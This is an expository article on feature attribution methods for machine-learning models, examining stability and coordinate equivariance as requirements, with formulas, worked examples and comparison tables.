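# Stability and coordinate equivariance as requirements for feature attribution methods

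## Feature attributions and the coordinates they are written in

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number meant to measure how much that feature contributed. The features may be columns of a table, pixels of an image or words of a text. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, define such a method as a map φ that takes an input x and a model f and returns a vector φ(x, f) with one entry per feature.

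The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* gives an example of a model that predicts apartment prices. For one apartment (50 m², second floor, a park nearby, cats banned), the model predicts €300,000, while its average prediction over all apartments is €310,000. A possible attribution is +€30,000 for the park, +€10,000 for the area, €0 for the floor and −€50,000 for the ban on cats. These add up to −€10,000, the difference between this prediction and the average.

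People usually view attributions for images as heatmaps. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of the same book, includes a photograph of a dog with a book. The image classifier VGG-16 labels the photograph "greyhound" with probability 35%. Two methods, the gradient and SmoothGrad, highlight the dog and some areas around the book. A third, Grad-CAM, highlights only the book area. All three maps explain the same output of the same network, and there is no ground truth to check them against.

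Disagreement of this sort is common. Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (cited in Sarpong and Commey, 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*). Some researchers have therefore started from requirements that any good method should meet. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, did so because no empirical test they could think of distinguished faults in the attribution method from faults in the model. Stability and coordinate equivariance are two such requirements.

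### The common methods

Let f turn an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into one number. For a classifier, that number is the score of one class. The simplest attribution is the gradient, also known as saliency:

aᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

The gradient attribution for feature i is the rate at which the prediction changes when feature i changes and the others stay fixed. Many heatmaps show its absolute value. The gradient depends only on how the function behaves near the input, so it can be 0 for a feature that affects the prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the prediction is 1 there and 0 at x = 0.

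Gradient times input multiplies each rate by the feature's value:

aᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

For a linear model with weights wᵢ it returns wᵢxᵢ, the term that feature i adds to the sum. SmoothGrad keeps the plain gradient but averages it over K noisy copies of the input:

aᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from a Gaussian of variance σ²

*Saliency Maps* gives the usual settings as 50 copies and a σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range. Sarpong and Commey point out that the average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred version of f. This is not true of versions that take absolute values before averaging.

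Other methods compare x with a baseline x′, a reference input that stands for the absence of the features: a black image, say, or the average of the data. They mostly aim at completeness, which means that the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′). (The apartment example is complete in this sense, with the average prediction in the place of f(x′).) Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, walks in a straight line from the baseline to the input and collects gradients on the way:

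aᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

The attribution to feature i is therefore the average gradient along the line times the change in feature i. Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the integrands sum to the derivative of f along the line. In the flat-topped example with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the attribution is ½ × 2 = 1, the whole change in f. The attributions can depend heavily on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), where Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½) with baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0).

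Baseline Shapley values come from cooperative game theory. Let v(S) be the prediction for a hybrid input that has the values of x for the features in the set S and baseline values for the rest. Then

aᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

In the Shapley formula, aᵢ is the average change in the prediction when feature i is switched from its baseline to its actual value, with the features switched one at a time in random order. The changes along any one order add up to f(x) − f(x′), so this method is complete too, but its attributions can differ from those of Integrated Gradients. For f = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), Integrated Gradients attributes the whole change to x₁, while the Shapley formula attributes ½ to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between those two answers "somewhat subjective".

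SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, keeps the Shapley formula and changes v:

v(S) = E( f(X) | X agrees with x on S )

The value v(S) is now the expected prediction given the features in S. This is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximate it by treating the features as independent. Treating the model as linear as well gives the baseline Shapley value with the average input as the baseline. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives feature i the attribution wᵢ(xᵢ − E(xᵢ)).

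LIME fits a simple model g, usually linear, to the behaviour of f around x, and the coefficients of g are the attributions:

minimise over g: Σₘ π(m) · ( f(xₘ) − g(m) )² + Ω(g)

Here m is a list of on/off switches and xₘ is the input with the "off" features replaced. In images, the switches control patches, and a patch that is off takes the average of neighbouring pixels. The weight π is larger for inputs closer to x, and Ω penalises complicated g. Lundberg and Lee proved that one choice of π, with no penalty, makes the coefficients of g equal to the Shapley values. LIME's heuristically chosen weights do not produce Shapley values.

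Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) works inside a neural network. It starts with the prediction at the output and passes it backwards, layer by layer, as "relevance" R:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( xᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖwₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

Each neuron j divides its relevance among the neurons below it in proportion to their contributions xᵢwᵢⱼ, where xᵢ is now the activation of neuron i and wᵢⱼ is the weight from i to j. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. A common variant adds a small ε to the denominator of these proportions to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Sarpong and Commey report that this variant reduces to gradient times input in a network with no bias terms and only ReLU units, which compute max(0, u).

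Grad-CAM also needs access to the network, and applies to convolutional image networks. It stops at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps A₁, A₂, … record where in the image the network detected each of its learned patterns:

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ), with αₖ the average of ∂f/∂Aₖ over all positions

The result is a coarse grid, which software stretches to the size of the image so that every pixel has a number.

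### The same input in other coordinates

All of these formulas presuppose that somebody has already decided how to describe the input. Feature coordinates are the numbers in that description, and they depend on a choice of units, origin and basis. A change of coordinates has the form

z = Ax + b

where A is an invertible matrix and b a fixed vector. A diagonal A changes units. The vector b moves the origin, as when one adds 273.15 to turn degrees Celsius into kelvins. Off-diagonal entries in A build new features out of mixtures of the old ones. A baseline is an input like any other and moves to Ax′ + b.

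When the input coordinates change, the model has to change too. The rewritten model is f̃(z) = f(A⁻¹(z − b)), which converts z back to the old coordinates and applies f, so every prediction stays the same. In a neural network, only the first layer changes. If that layer computes Wx + c, the new one has weights WA⁻¹ and bias c − WA⁻¹b. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) used the simplest case in its experiments, adding a constant to every input and changing the first-layer bias to cancel it.

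Suppose a model predicts the cost of a delivery in euros as 3 × kilometres + 2 × hours, and a trip covers 10 kilometres in one hour. The table describes this trip in three ways. The last row replaces hours with "delay", the number of hours beyond what the trip would take at 20 kilometres per hour.

| Coordinates | Trip | Model | Prediction | Gradient | Gradient times input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
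| kilometres, hours | (10, 1) | 3 × km + 2 × hours | 32 | (3, 2) | (30, 2) |
| metres, hours | (10,000, 1) | 0.003 × m + 2 × hours | 32 | (0.003, 2) | (30, 2) |
| kilometres, delay | (10, 0.5) | 3.1 × km + 2 × delay | 32 | (3.1, 2) | (31, 1) |

Distance has a larger gradient than time when it is measured in kilometres. Measuring it in metres reduces its gradient from 3 to 0.003, so the gradient for time is then more than 600 times as large. The trip, the cost and the model are the same in both cases, so the ranking depends partly on the unit.

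In the third row, the gradient for distance changed even though its unit did not. scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* describes a coefficient as the relationship between a feature and the target when all other features are held constant. An extra kilometre costs €3 if duration is held constant, but €3.10 if delay is held constant, because the trip then also takes another twentieth of an hour.

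All of these gradients are correct. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that the gradient with respect to a model's internal parameters is likewise a valid derivative in every coordinate system, but that its raw size does not establish which components matter. The paper sets input attributions aside because changing the parameter coordinates does not change the input gradient of a fixed function. Changing the input coordinates does change that gradient, as the table shows.

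A change of units affects a displacement, meaning a change in the input, differently from a gradient. A trip that grows by 1 kilometre grows by 1,000 metres, so switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the displacement's entry by 1,000 and divides the gradient's entry by 1,000. In general, a displacement Δx becomes AΔx (the shift b cancels), which is the vector law. A gradient g becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀg, the inverse transpose of A times g, which is the covector law. The two changes must compensate for each other because the gradient times the displacement is the predicted change in cost, and an extra kilometre costs €3 whichever unit it is measured in.

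### Measuring how much an attribution moves

For a model with several outputs, the Jacobian J is the matrix of partial derivatives, with one row per output and one column per feature. A small displacement Δx changes the outputs by roughly JΔx. If the outputs are 3x₁ and 0.5x₂, then J has the rows (3, 0) and (0, 0.5). With a single output, J is the gradient written as a row.

The norm of a vector, ‖v‖, is its length, so ‖(3, 4)‖ = 5. The singular values of a matrix measure how much it stretches vectors along its principal directions. The J above turns a circle of radius 1 into an ellipse with half-axes 3 and 0.5, so its singular values are 3 and 0.5. The norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, here 3. Inverting a matrix inverts its singular values, here to ⅓ and 2, so the inverse of J magnifies a direction that J shrinks.

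A Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input, over all pairs of inputs. For 3x it is 3. For x² between 0 and 10 it is 20, the slope at x = 10. The gradient of x² is 2x, which has a Lipschitz constant of 2. The last two constants are easy to confuse, but 20 limits how fast the prediction changes, while 2 limits how fast the gradient attribution changes.

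These measures also depend on coordinates. The delivery model's Jacobian has norm √13 (about 3.6) in kilometres and hours, but about 2.0 in metres and hours.

Stability requires that nearby inputs to the same model receive nearby attributions, so that some finite L satisfies ‖φ(x, f) − φ(y, f)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all inputs x and y. Coordinate equivariance requires that the attribution transform as a vector when the input and the model are both rewritten in new coordinates, so that φ(Ax + b, f̃) = Aφ(x, f), where f̃ is the rewritten model.

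## What stability requires and why it is asked for

A single constant L that holds for every pair of inputs is more than most researchers demand. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, pointed out that there is no reason to expect similar explanations for inputs that are far apart. Their version is local. It compares x only with inputs y within a small distance ε and takes the worst case:

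L(x) = max over y within ε of x of ‖φ(x, f) − φ(y, f)‖ / ‖x − y‖

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola set no threshold for stability, because what is reasonable depends on the application. They use the ratio only to compare methods. They search for the worst y with at most 200 evaluations per search, so their figures are lower bounds. For tables of categorical data, where a tiny change to an input has no meaning, they compare x only with other examples in the test data.

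Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, dropped the division. Their max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution within a ball of radius r:

S(x, r) = max over y within r of x of ‖φ(y, f) − φ(x, f)‖

If the local Lipschitz ratio within the ball is at most L, then S is at most Lr. The converse fails because an attribution that jumps at x has an infinite ratio there but can have a small max-sensitivity.

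People who look at a heatmap mostly notice which pixels are brightest, so other measures compare the order of the attributions rather than their sizes. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, used Spearman's rank correlation and the overlap between the k most important features before and after the change. For photographs, they used the top 1,000 pixels.

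Distance and order can disagree. In both rows of this table, the input moves by 0.1.

| Attribution before | Attribution after | Change | Ratio to input change | Rank correlation | Top feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.50, 0.48, 0.02) | (0.48, 0.50, 0.02) | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.5 | different |
| (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (1.00, 0.60, 0.40) | 0.62 | 6.2 | 1 | same |

A bank that must name the main reason for refusing a loan should worry about the first row, even though that row has a much better Lipschitz ratio.

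Worst-case measures also react to a single bad neighbour, however rare. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, instead apply small random changes, compute the mean drift Δ of the attribution, and report 1/(1 + Δ), so a score of 1 means no drift. Averaging is sensible for sensor noise but a poor choice if somebody may be tampering with the input, because an attacker will look for the rare bad neighbour.

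Sengupta and colleagues apply the same score to drift that comes from retraining the model. Robustness to retraining is often also called stability, but it differs from the requirement discussed here, which keeps the model fixed and changes the input. In *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), for example, a ranking is stable if equally good models share it. If two strongly correlated features have equal effects and symmetrical roles, any model that ranks the first above the second has a mirror image that predicts equally well and ranks the second above the first.

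### Hard and soft stability

Other work uses "stability" to mean a property of one explanation of one input. In *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, Xue, Alur and Wong (2023) turn the attribution into a selection of features, such as the top 25%. They set all other features to zero and run the model on what remains. The explanation is stable if revealing more features, in any combination, never changes the predicted class.

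With m unselected features there are 2ᵐ combinations, too many to check for an image. Xue and colleagues therefore define two weaker versions of stability with a radius r. An explanation is incrementally stable if adding any set of up to r features to the selection preserves the class. It is decrementally stable if removing any set of up to r unselected features from the complete input preserves the class. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) calls the incremental version hard stability. It shows a photograph of a sea turtle in which the features LIME selects are enough for the model to recognise a loggerhead turtle, but adding three more features changes the class to "coral reef".

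Xue and colleagues can guarantee a radius if revealing or hiding one feature changes each class probability by at most some λ. The top two probabilities can then approach each other by at most 2λ per feature, so the class is safe up to

r = (p₁ − p₂) / 2λ

where p₁ and p₂ are the top two probabilities for the selected features. If p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.2 and λ = ⅛, then r = 2.4, and no two additional features can change the class.

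Ordinary networks have no known λ, so Xue and colleagues build a model that has one. They average the network's predictions over random copies of the input in which each feature is kept with probability λ. A feature can affect the prediction only in copies that keep it, so revealing it changes the average by at most λ. The guarantee applies to this averaged model and not to the original network. A smaller λ also lowers accuracy because each copy keeps fewer features. With λ = ⅛, a copy keeps only an eighth of them on average.

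Soft stability, which Jin and colleagues introduced, replaces "never" with a probability. The stability rate is the share of all ways of adding up to r features that leave the class unchanged. Random sampling can estimate it for any model, with no averaging:

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / 2ε²

With enough samples, the estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = δ = 0.1, 150 samples are enough. Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for hard stability, which means that no addition changes the class. If 22 random additions all preserve the class, one can be 90% confident that at most 10% of additions would change it. The certificate is therefore weaker than its name suggests, because it allows some additions to change the class.

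Neither notion compares the explanations of two inputs, so both are independent of stability in the Lipschitz sense. Suppose a model answers "yes" if either of two features exceeds ½, and the explanation selects the larger feature. At (0.91, 0.90) it selects the first. Adding the second cannot change the "yes", so the explanation is hard-stable. But at (0.90, 0.91), only 0.014 away, it selects the second, so it is not Lipschitz-stable. Now suppose the model uses only the second feature and the explanation always selects the first. This explanation is Lipschitz-stable because it is the same for every input, but it is not hard-stable, because at either input revealing the second feature turns a "no" into a "yes".

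### The argument for similar explanations

The usual case for requiring similar attributions at nearby inputs goes roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a prediction describes how the model behaves near the input.
2. The model behaves almost the same way at inputs that are close together.
3. Therefore, inputs that are close together should have almost the same explanation.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that an explanation can only be valid around a point if it stays roughly constant there. They add that somebody may want to use the explanation as a simple substitute for the model on similar inputs, which won't work if it changes from one input to the next. Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a clinician who might take a biopsy where the heatmap is brightest. It would be disconcerting if a visually identical scan with the same diagnosis were brightest somewhere else.

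The first premise fits some methods better than others. LIME's attributions describe a neighbourhood of x by construction. The gradient describes only the point x, and its definition does not guarantee that the same rates hold a short distance away. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values compare x with a baseline that may be very far from it, so much of the behaviour they summarise is far from x. Both can still be stable. In Integrated Gradients, for example, a slight change in x moves the line from the baseline to x only slightly, and the average gradient along that line changes little if the gradient itself changes slowly. For a one-layer model, *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) shows that the stability of both the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients depends on the model's curvature, and that the stability of Integrated Gradients also depends on the distance to the baseline.

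The argument also assumes, without saying so, that the explanation depends only on the model's behaviour. In many methods, parts of the method itself can change the explanation too. LIME draws random samples and can produce different explanations of the same input on different runs, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) note in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, study a method that weights the points along the path. They separate drift caused by the model's response to the changed input from drift caused by changes in the method's own weights. Raising τ, a setting of the method, shrinks their bound on the second kind of drift in proportion to 1/(2τ) and does not change their bound on the first. Drift in the weights is not information about how the model responds, so this part of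 the case for stability seems hard to dispute.

### Similar predictions with different slopes

The second premise causes most of the problems because "behaves" is ambiguous. A model can make almost the same prediction for two inputs but respond in opposite ways to further changes in them.

The function f(x) = ε sin(x/ε²), where ε is a small positive number, has values between −ε and ε. Its slope, which is the gradient attribution, is cos(x/ε²)/ε and ranges from −1/ε to 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, every prediction is within 0.01 of zero, but the attribution can go from 100 to −100 when x changes by about 0.0003.

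Bounding the model's Lipschitz constant does not prevent this, because it limits the size of the gradient but not its rate of change, which depends on the second derivative. The previous function has a Lipschitz constant of 1/e, so a bound of 1 would exclude it. But the same bound would allow f(x) = e² sin(x/e²), whose slope, cos(x/e²), never exceeds 1 in size but still goes from 1 to −1 over the same tiny distance. The Lipschitz constant of that slope is 1/e², which is 10,000 for e = 0.01.

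In a network of ReLU units, the gradient can change abruptly. The function max(0, x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its gradient is 0 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. For the inputs −0.001 and 0.001, the ratio of the change in gradient to the change in input is 1/0.002 = 500. This ratio grows without limit as the two inputs approach zero, so no finite L bounds it. The max-sensitivity here is never more than 1, and Yeh and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer their max-sensitivity measure for ReLU networks.

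*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which already listed "explanation continuity" as a desirable property, has an example with two features:

f(x) = max(0, ½ max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½ max(0, x₂ − x₁) + ½ max(0, x₁ + x₂))

Whenever x₁ + x₂ is positive, this is the larger of x₁ and x₂, so the prediction is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1). The gradient is (1, 0) at the first input and (0, 1) at the second, so all of the attribution moves from one feature to the other while the prediction stays the same.

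Low curvature does keep the gradient steady. For a one-layer model f(x) = H(w·x), the gradient is H′(w·x)w, and its Lipschitz constant is at most ‖w‖² times the largest value of |H″|. Even then, small changes to many features add up. If w has n entries of 1/√n each, its length is 1, and increasing every feature by ε changes w·x by ε√n. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so w·x changes by about 388ε. Ghorbani and colleagues use a similar argument to explain why attributions for images are so fragile.

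In the one-layer model, the change that most disturbs the gradient also disturbs the prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this may not be true with two layers. They also compared the direction that most disturbs the attribution with the one that most disturbs the prediction for 1,000 small photographs. They conclude that the two kinds of fragility can be orthogonal.

The argument works only if "behaves" means the same thing in both premises. If it refers to the prediction, the second premise is often true, but a gradient attribution doesn't describe the prediction. If it refers to how the prediction responds to further changes in the input, the gradient does describe that, but the second premise can be false.

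### Whether an erratic model should get a steady explanation

If a model's gradient changes sharply, a correct report of the gradient must change sharply too. Ghorbani and colleagues accept that their saliency maps from before and after perturbation both correctly capture the network's sensitivity, and that the difference between the maps comes from the network.

A common reply is to compare explanations only where the model's decision stays the same. Ghorbani and colleagues imposed this condition in 2017. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar make it a formal filter by discarding every pair of images whose predicted class differs and reporting how many pairs remain. On average, 63% of pairs remained for ImageNet, 29% for COCO and 11.5% for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 figure is partly due to the set-up, since the networks kept output layers for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Without the filter, many of the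 comparisons would be between explanations of different decisions.

*Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter condition, under which two inputs count as similar only if they are close and the model's scores for the predicted class differ by at most a chosen amount. Closeness alone was a poor guide in their example, where the model misclassified about half of the noisy images when uniform noise of up to ±0.05 was added to each pixel, and 85% when the noise was up to ±0.06.

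These filters remove a real confusion, but they do not answer the objection. In the two-feature example, the inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) pass both filters with a score difference of zero, yet the gradient still differs between them.

Another reply is to divide the drift by the change in the model's behaviour instead of the change in the input. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, motivate this with a small network in which all the perturbed inputs keep their class. For some of them, the activations inside the network are far from those of the original input and resemble those of the other class. The network has reached the same answer by another route, and they argue that the explanation should then differ. One of their measures is relative output stability:

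max over y of ‖(φ(x, f) − φ(y, f)) / φ(x, f)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(y)‖, c)

The inner division is entry by entry, h gives the class scores, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The maximum runs over nearby inputs with the same predicted class. Relative representation stability replaces the change in h with the percentage change in the activations of a hidden layer. Similarly, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) trains networks whose explanations may change no faster than a small set of learned concepts.

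Dividing by the change in output makes the objector's cases look even less stable, because when the prediction stays the same and the gradient changes sharply, the denominator is as small as it can be and the measured instability is enormous. Hidden activations are a better measure of behaviour, since they can differ where the outputs agree, but using them requires choosing a layer and a distance. However, if "behaviour" included the gradient itself, the drift of the gradient attribution relative to the change in behaviour would always be 1, and the requirement would exclude nothing.

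It may be better to judge the model and the attribution method together than to ask which of them is responsible for a swing in the attribution. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) argues that a claim of stability means little unless it names both. Whether a pair is stable enough depends on what people want from the explanation. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider an image classifier that relies partly on background noise, and on different noise in different images. An engineer debugging the classifier should see the noisy pixels in the explanation. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the images should not, because swings caused by the noise can be useless for that purpose even when they correctly reflect the model. The explanation this person needs may have to be even more stable than the model.

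Stability can even make an explanation less useful. One purpose of an explanation is recourse, meaning advice on how to change the input to get a better outcome. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, treat the attribution as a direction in which to move, and illustrate the problem with the model f(x) = x². Suppose a person can change x by at most 2 and wants to raise the prediction by at least 1. Only increasing x works if it is above 0.75, only decreasing it works if it is below −0.75, and either works in between. A useful attribution is therefore positive above 0.75 and negative below −0.75. If it is also continuous, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives the person no advice even though either direction would work.

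This model is very smooth, yet the gradient and SmoothGrad both return 2x, which is zero at x = 0. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this problem is general. Except in trivial cases, for any measure of success that depends only on the predictions before and after the change, some continuous model has no attribution that is both continuous and always useful for recourse. They suggest returning a set of directions instead of one. At x = 0 the set would contain both left and right, and it could change more gradually as x changes.

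### The constant explanation

A method that returns the same vector for every input has a Lipschitz constant of zero. Yeh and colleagues point out that this uninformative method gets the best possible score on their own measure of sensitivity. Similarly, Xue and colleagues note that an explanation that selects every feature trivially satisfies hard stability, because there are no features left to add. Stability is therefore not sufficient for a good attribution, and the recourse example shows that it is not necessary for every purpose.

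The problem also affects methods in real use. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) reports local Lipschitz scores for seven methods on a vision transformer that classifies buildings. The two methods that ignore which class the model predicted had the best scores, 1.8 and 2.3, while the other five scored between 3.6 and 13.5. Ignoring the predicted class removes one source of change in the attribution map.

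Yeh and colleagues argue that making attributions more stable need not push them towards a constant attribution. They measure an attribution's infidelity as its mean squared error in predicting how much the model's output changes when the input changes substantially. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad had a lower max-sensitivity than the plain gradient (0.23 against 0.86) and a lower infidelity (1.84 against 4.12). The plain gradient was picking up small local fluctuations that did not help predict larger changes.

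SmoothGrad becomes more stable as the standard deviation of its noise, σ, increases. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) bounds its Lipschitz constant by a quantity that grows with the model's largest gradient and shrinks as σ increases. For max(0, x), the averaged gradient rises gradually from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, with a slope of at most 0.4/σ.

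But the smoothed attribution measures something different. For f(x) = e sin(x/e²) with e = 0.01, averaging over noise with σ = 0.001 cancels the swings in the gradient, and SmoothGrad returns practically zero everywhere. This describes the function well over a distance of 0.001, where it has no trend, but badly at x, where the slope may be 100. Sarpong and Commey see the real conflict as one between fidelity to the model at x and fidelity averaged over a neighbourhood.

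## What coordinate equivariance requires and why it is asked for

Stability compares the explanations of two inputs, while coordinate equivariance compares the explanations of one input described in two ways. Whether those two explanations agree depends on what kind of quantity the attribution is. In the delivery example, the trip's 10 kilometres are a distance, the €3 per kilometre is a rate, and the €30 that the distance adds to the cost is an amount of money. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the distance figure by 1,000, divides the rate figure by 1,000, and leaves the €30 unchanged.

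### Three transformation laws

Let z = Ax + b be the new coordinates and f̃ the rewritten model. An attribution can then behave in one of these ways:

vector law: φ(z, f̃) = Aφ(x, f)

covector law: φ(z, f̃) = (A⁻¹)ᵀφ(x, f)

score invariance: φᵢ(z, f̃) = φᵢ(x, f) for every i, provided that each zᵢ depends on xᵢ alone

The vector law suits an attribution that is a change in the input, such as advice on what to alter. The covector law suits rates of change of the output with respect to the input. Score invariance suits shares of a prediction, which all have the unit of the output, so one can add and rank them.

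*Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) illustrates the difference between shares and displacements with the model f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), where the prediction is 2. Each feature contributes +1, so Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns the scores (1, 1). However, the model predicts 0 when given (1, 1) as an input. The pattern (1, −1), which raises one feature and lowers the other, reproduces the prediction of 2.

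Coordinate equivariance means obeying the vector law, which conflicts with completeness, the requirement that an attribution's entries sum to f(x) − f(x′). Changing one feature from kilometres to metres multiplies its entry by 1,000 but should leave the sum unchanged, because the predictions have not changed. That is possible only if the entry is zero. The same is true of every other feature, so a method that is both complete and coordinate-equivariant can return only zeros.

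Under the vector law, too, the ranking of features depends on their units. A displacement of 10 kilometres and 1 hour becomes 10,000 metres and 1 hour, and in neither form can the size of the distance be compared with that of the time. Ranking features by importance requires either score invariance or features that share a natural unit, as pixels do.

A gradient is no substitute for a displacement, even though software stores both as lists of n numbers. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that with two or more features no rule can turn a covector into a nonzero vector in a way that respects all invertible linear changes. Two features are enough to see why. Suppose the gradient is (1, 0) and the rule returns (p, q). The change

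z₁ = x₁, z₂ = cx₁ + dx₂

leaves this gradient as it was, so the rule must return (p, q) again. But the vector law demands (p, cp + dq). The two agree for every c and every nonzero d only if p = q = 0.

With a single feature, 1/g is such a rule, and it turns euros per kilometre into kilometres per euro. With more features, the conversion needs extra information, such as the covariance matrix Σ of the data. Σ becomes AΣAᵀ in the new coordinates, so Σg transforms as a vector.

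People do sometimes confuse covectors with displacements. Researchers who study language models often train a linear probe, a set of weights that predicts some property from the model's hidden activations. Some then add the same weights to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The weights are a covector, but adding them to the activations treats them as a displacement. Yao and colleagues point out that this makes sense only relative to a chosen notion of length and angle.

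### From shifts to curved coordinates

How demanding a law is depends on which coordinate changes one allows. The table is ordered roughly from the weakest demand to the strongest. In the table, a is the attribution in the old coordinates, and G is the Jacobian of the map g at x.

| Change | Formula | Example | Vector law | Covector law | Score invariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shift | z = x + b | Celsius to kelvins | a | a | a |
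| Rescaling | zᵢ = cᵢxᵢ | kilometres to metres | cᵢaᵢ | aᵢ/cᵢ | aᵢ |
| Monotone map of each feature | zᵢ = mᵢ(xᵢ) | income to log income | mᵢ′(xᵢ)aᵢ | aᵢ/mᵢ′(xᵢ) | aᵢ |
| Rotation | z = Qx | east and north to the axes of a street grid | Qa | Qa | no rule |
| Any invertible linear map | z = Ax | hours to delay | Aa | (A⁻¹)ᵀa | no rule |
| Smooth nonlinear map | z = g(x) | east and north to distance and bearing | Ga | (G⁻¹)ᵀa | no rule |

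The transformation laws are all the same under shifts, and the vector and covector laws are also the same under rotations, because the inverse of a rotation matrix is its transpose. A test that uses only shifts and rotations therefore cannot distinguish a gradient from a displacement, but a test that includes a change of units can.

The order is not strict, since neither rotations nor rescalings include the other. But every invertible matrix is the product of a rotation, a rescaling and another rotation (if reflections count as rotations), so a method that obeys the vector law under both rotations and rescalings obeys it under all invertible linear maps.

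The more coordinate changes one allows, the fewer quantities stay the same under all of them. Yao and colleagues list what each set of changes preserves. Shifts and rotations preserve lengths and angles. If one also allows rescaling all coordinates by the same factor, only angles and ratios of lengths stay the same. Allowing all invertible linear maps leaves only facts such as the dimension of a subspace or whether one subspace contains another.

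For curved coordinates, the vector law is exact only for infinitesimal displacements. When income rises from €20,000 to €40,000, for example, the law gives the wrong change in log income. The slope of the logarithm at €20,000 is 1/20,000, so by the law log income should rise by 1, but it rises by 0.69. The definition of coordinate equivariance used here is therefore limited to affine changes of coordinates, z = Ax + b.

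Score invariance requires each feature to keep its score, so it does not apply to changes that replace features with mixtures of them. In the delivery example, replacing hours with delay changes gradient times input for distance from 30 to 31, although distance is still in kilometres. Sometimes the total stays the same even though the individual scores change. *Covariance Eigenspace Provides Latent Attribution of Longitudinal Effects in Brain Age Gap* (2026) attributes a model's estimate of a person's age both to brain regions and to directions that mix the regions. The scores for the directions are not the regional scores in rotated form, but the total over a set of directions is the same for every orthonormal basis of the subspace they span.

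### Conditions that resemble coordinate equivariance

Several published requirements sound much like coordinate equivariance. They differ in what changes and what should stay the same.

| Condition | What changes | What should hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinate equivariance | the description of the input | φ(Ax + b, f̃) = Aφ(x, f) |
| Affine scale invariance | the unit and zero point of a feature | φ(z, f̃) = φ(x, f), where zᵢ = cxᵢ + d |
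| Input invariance | the origin | φ(x + b, f̃) = φ(x, f) |
| Implementation invariance | the inside of the model | φ(x, f₁) = φ(x, f₂), if f₁ and f₂ agree on all inputs |
| Symmetry equivariance | the input itself | φ(Px, f) = Pφ(x, f), if f(Px) = f(x) for all x |

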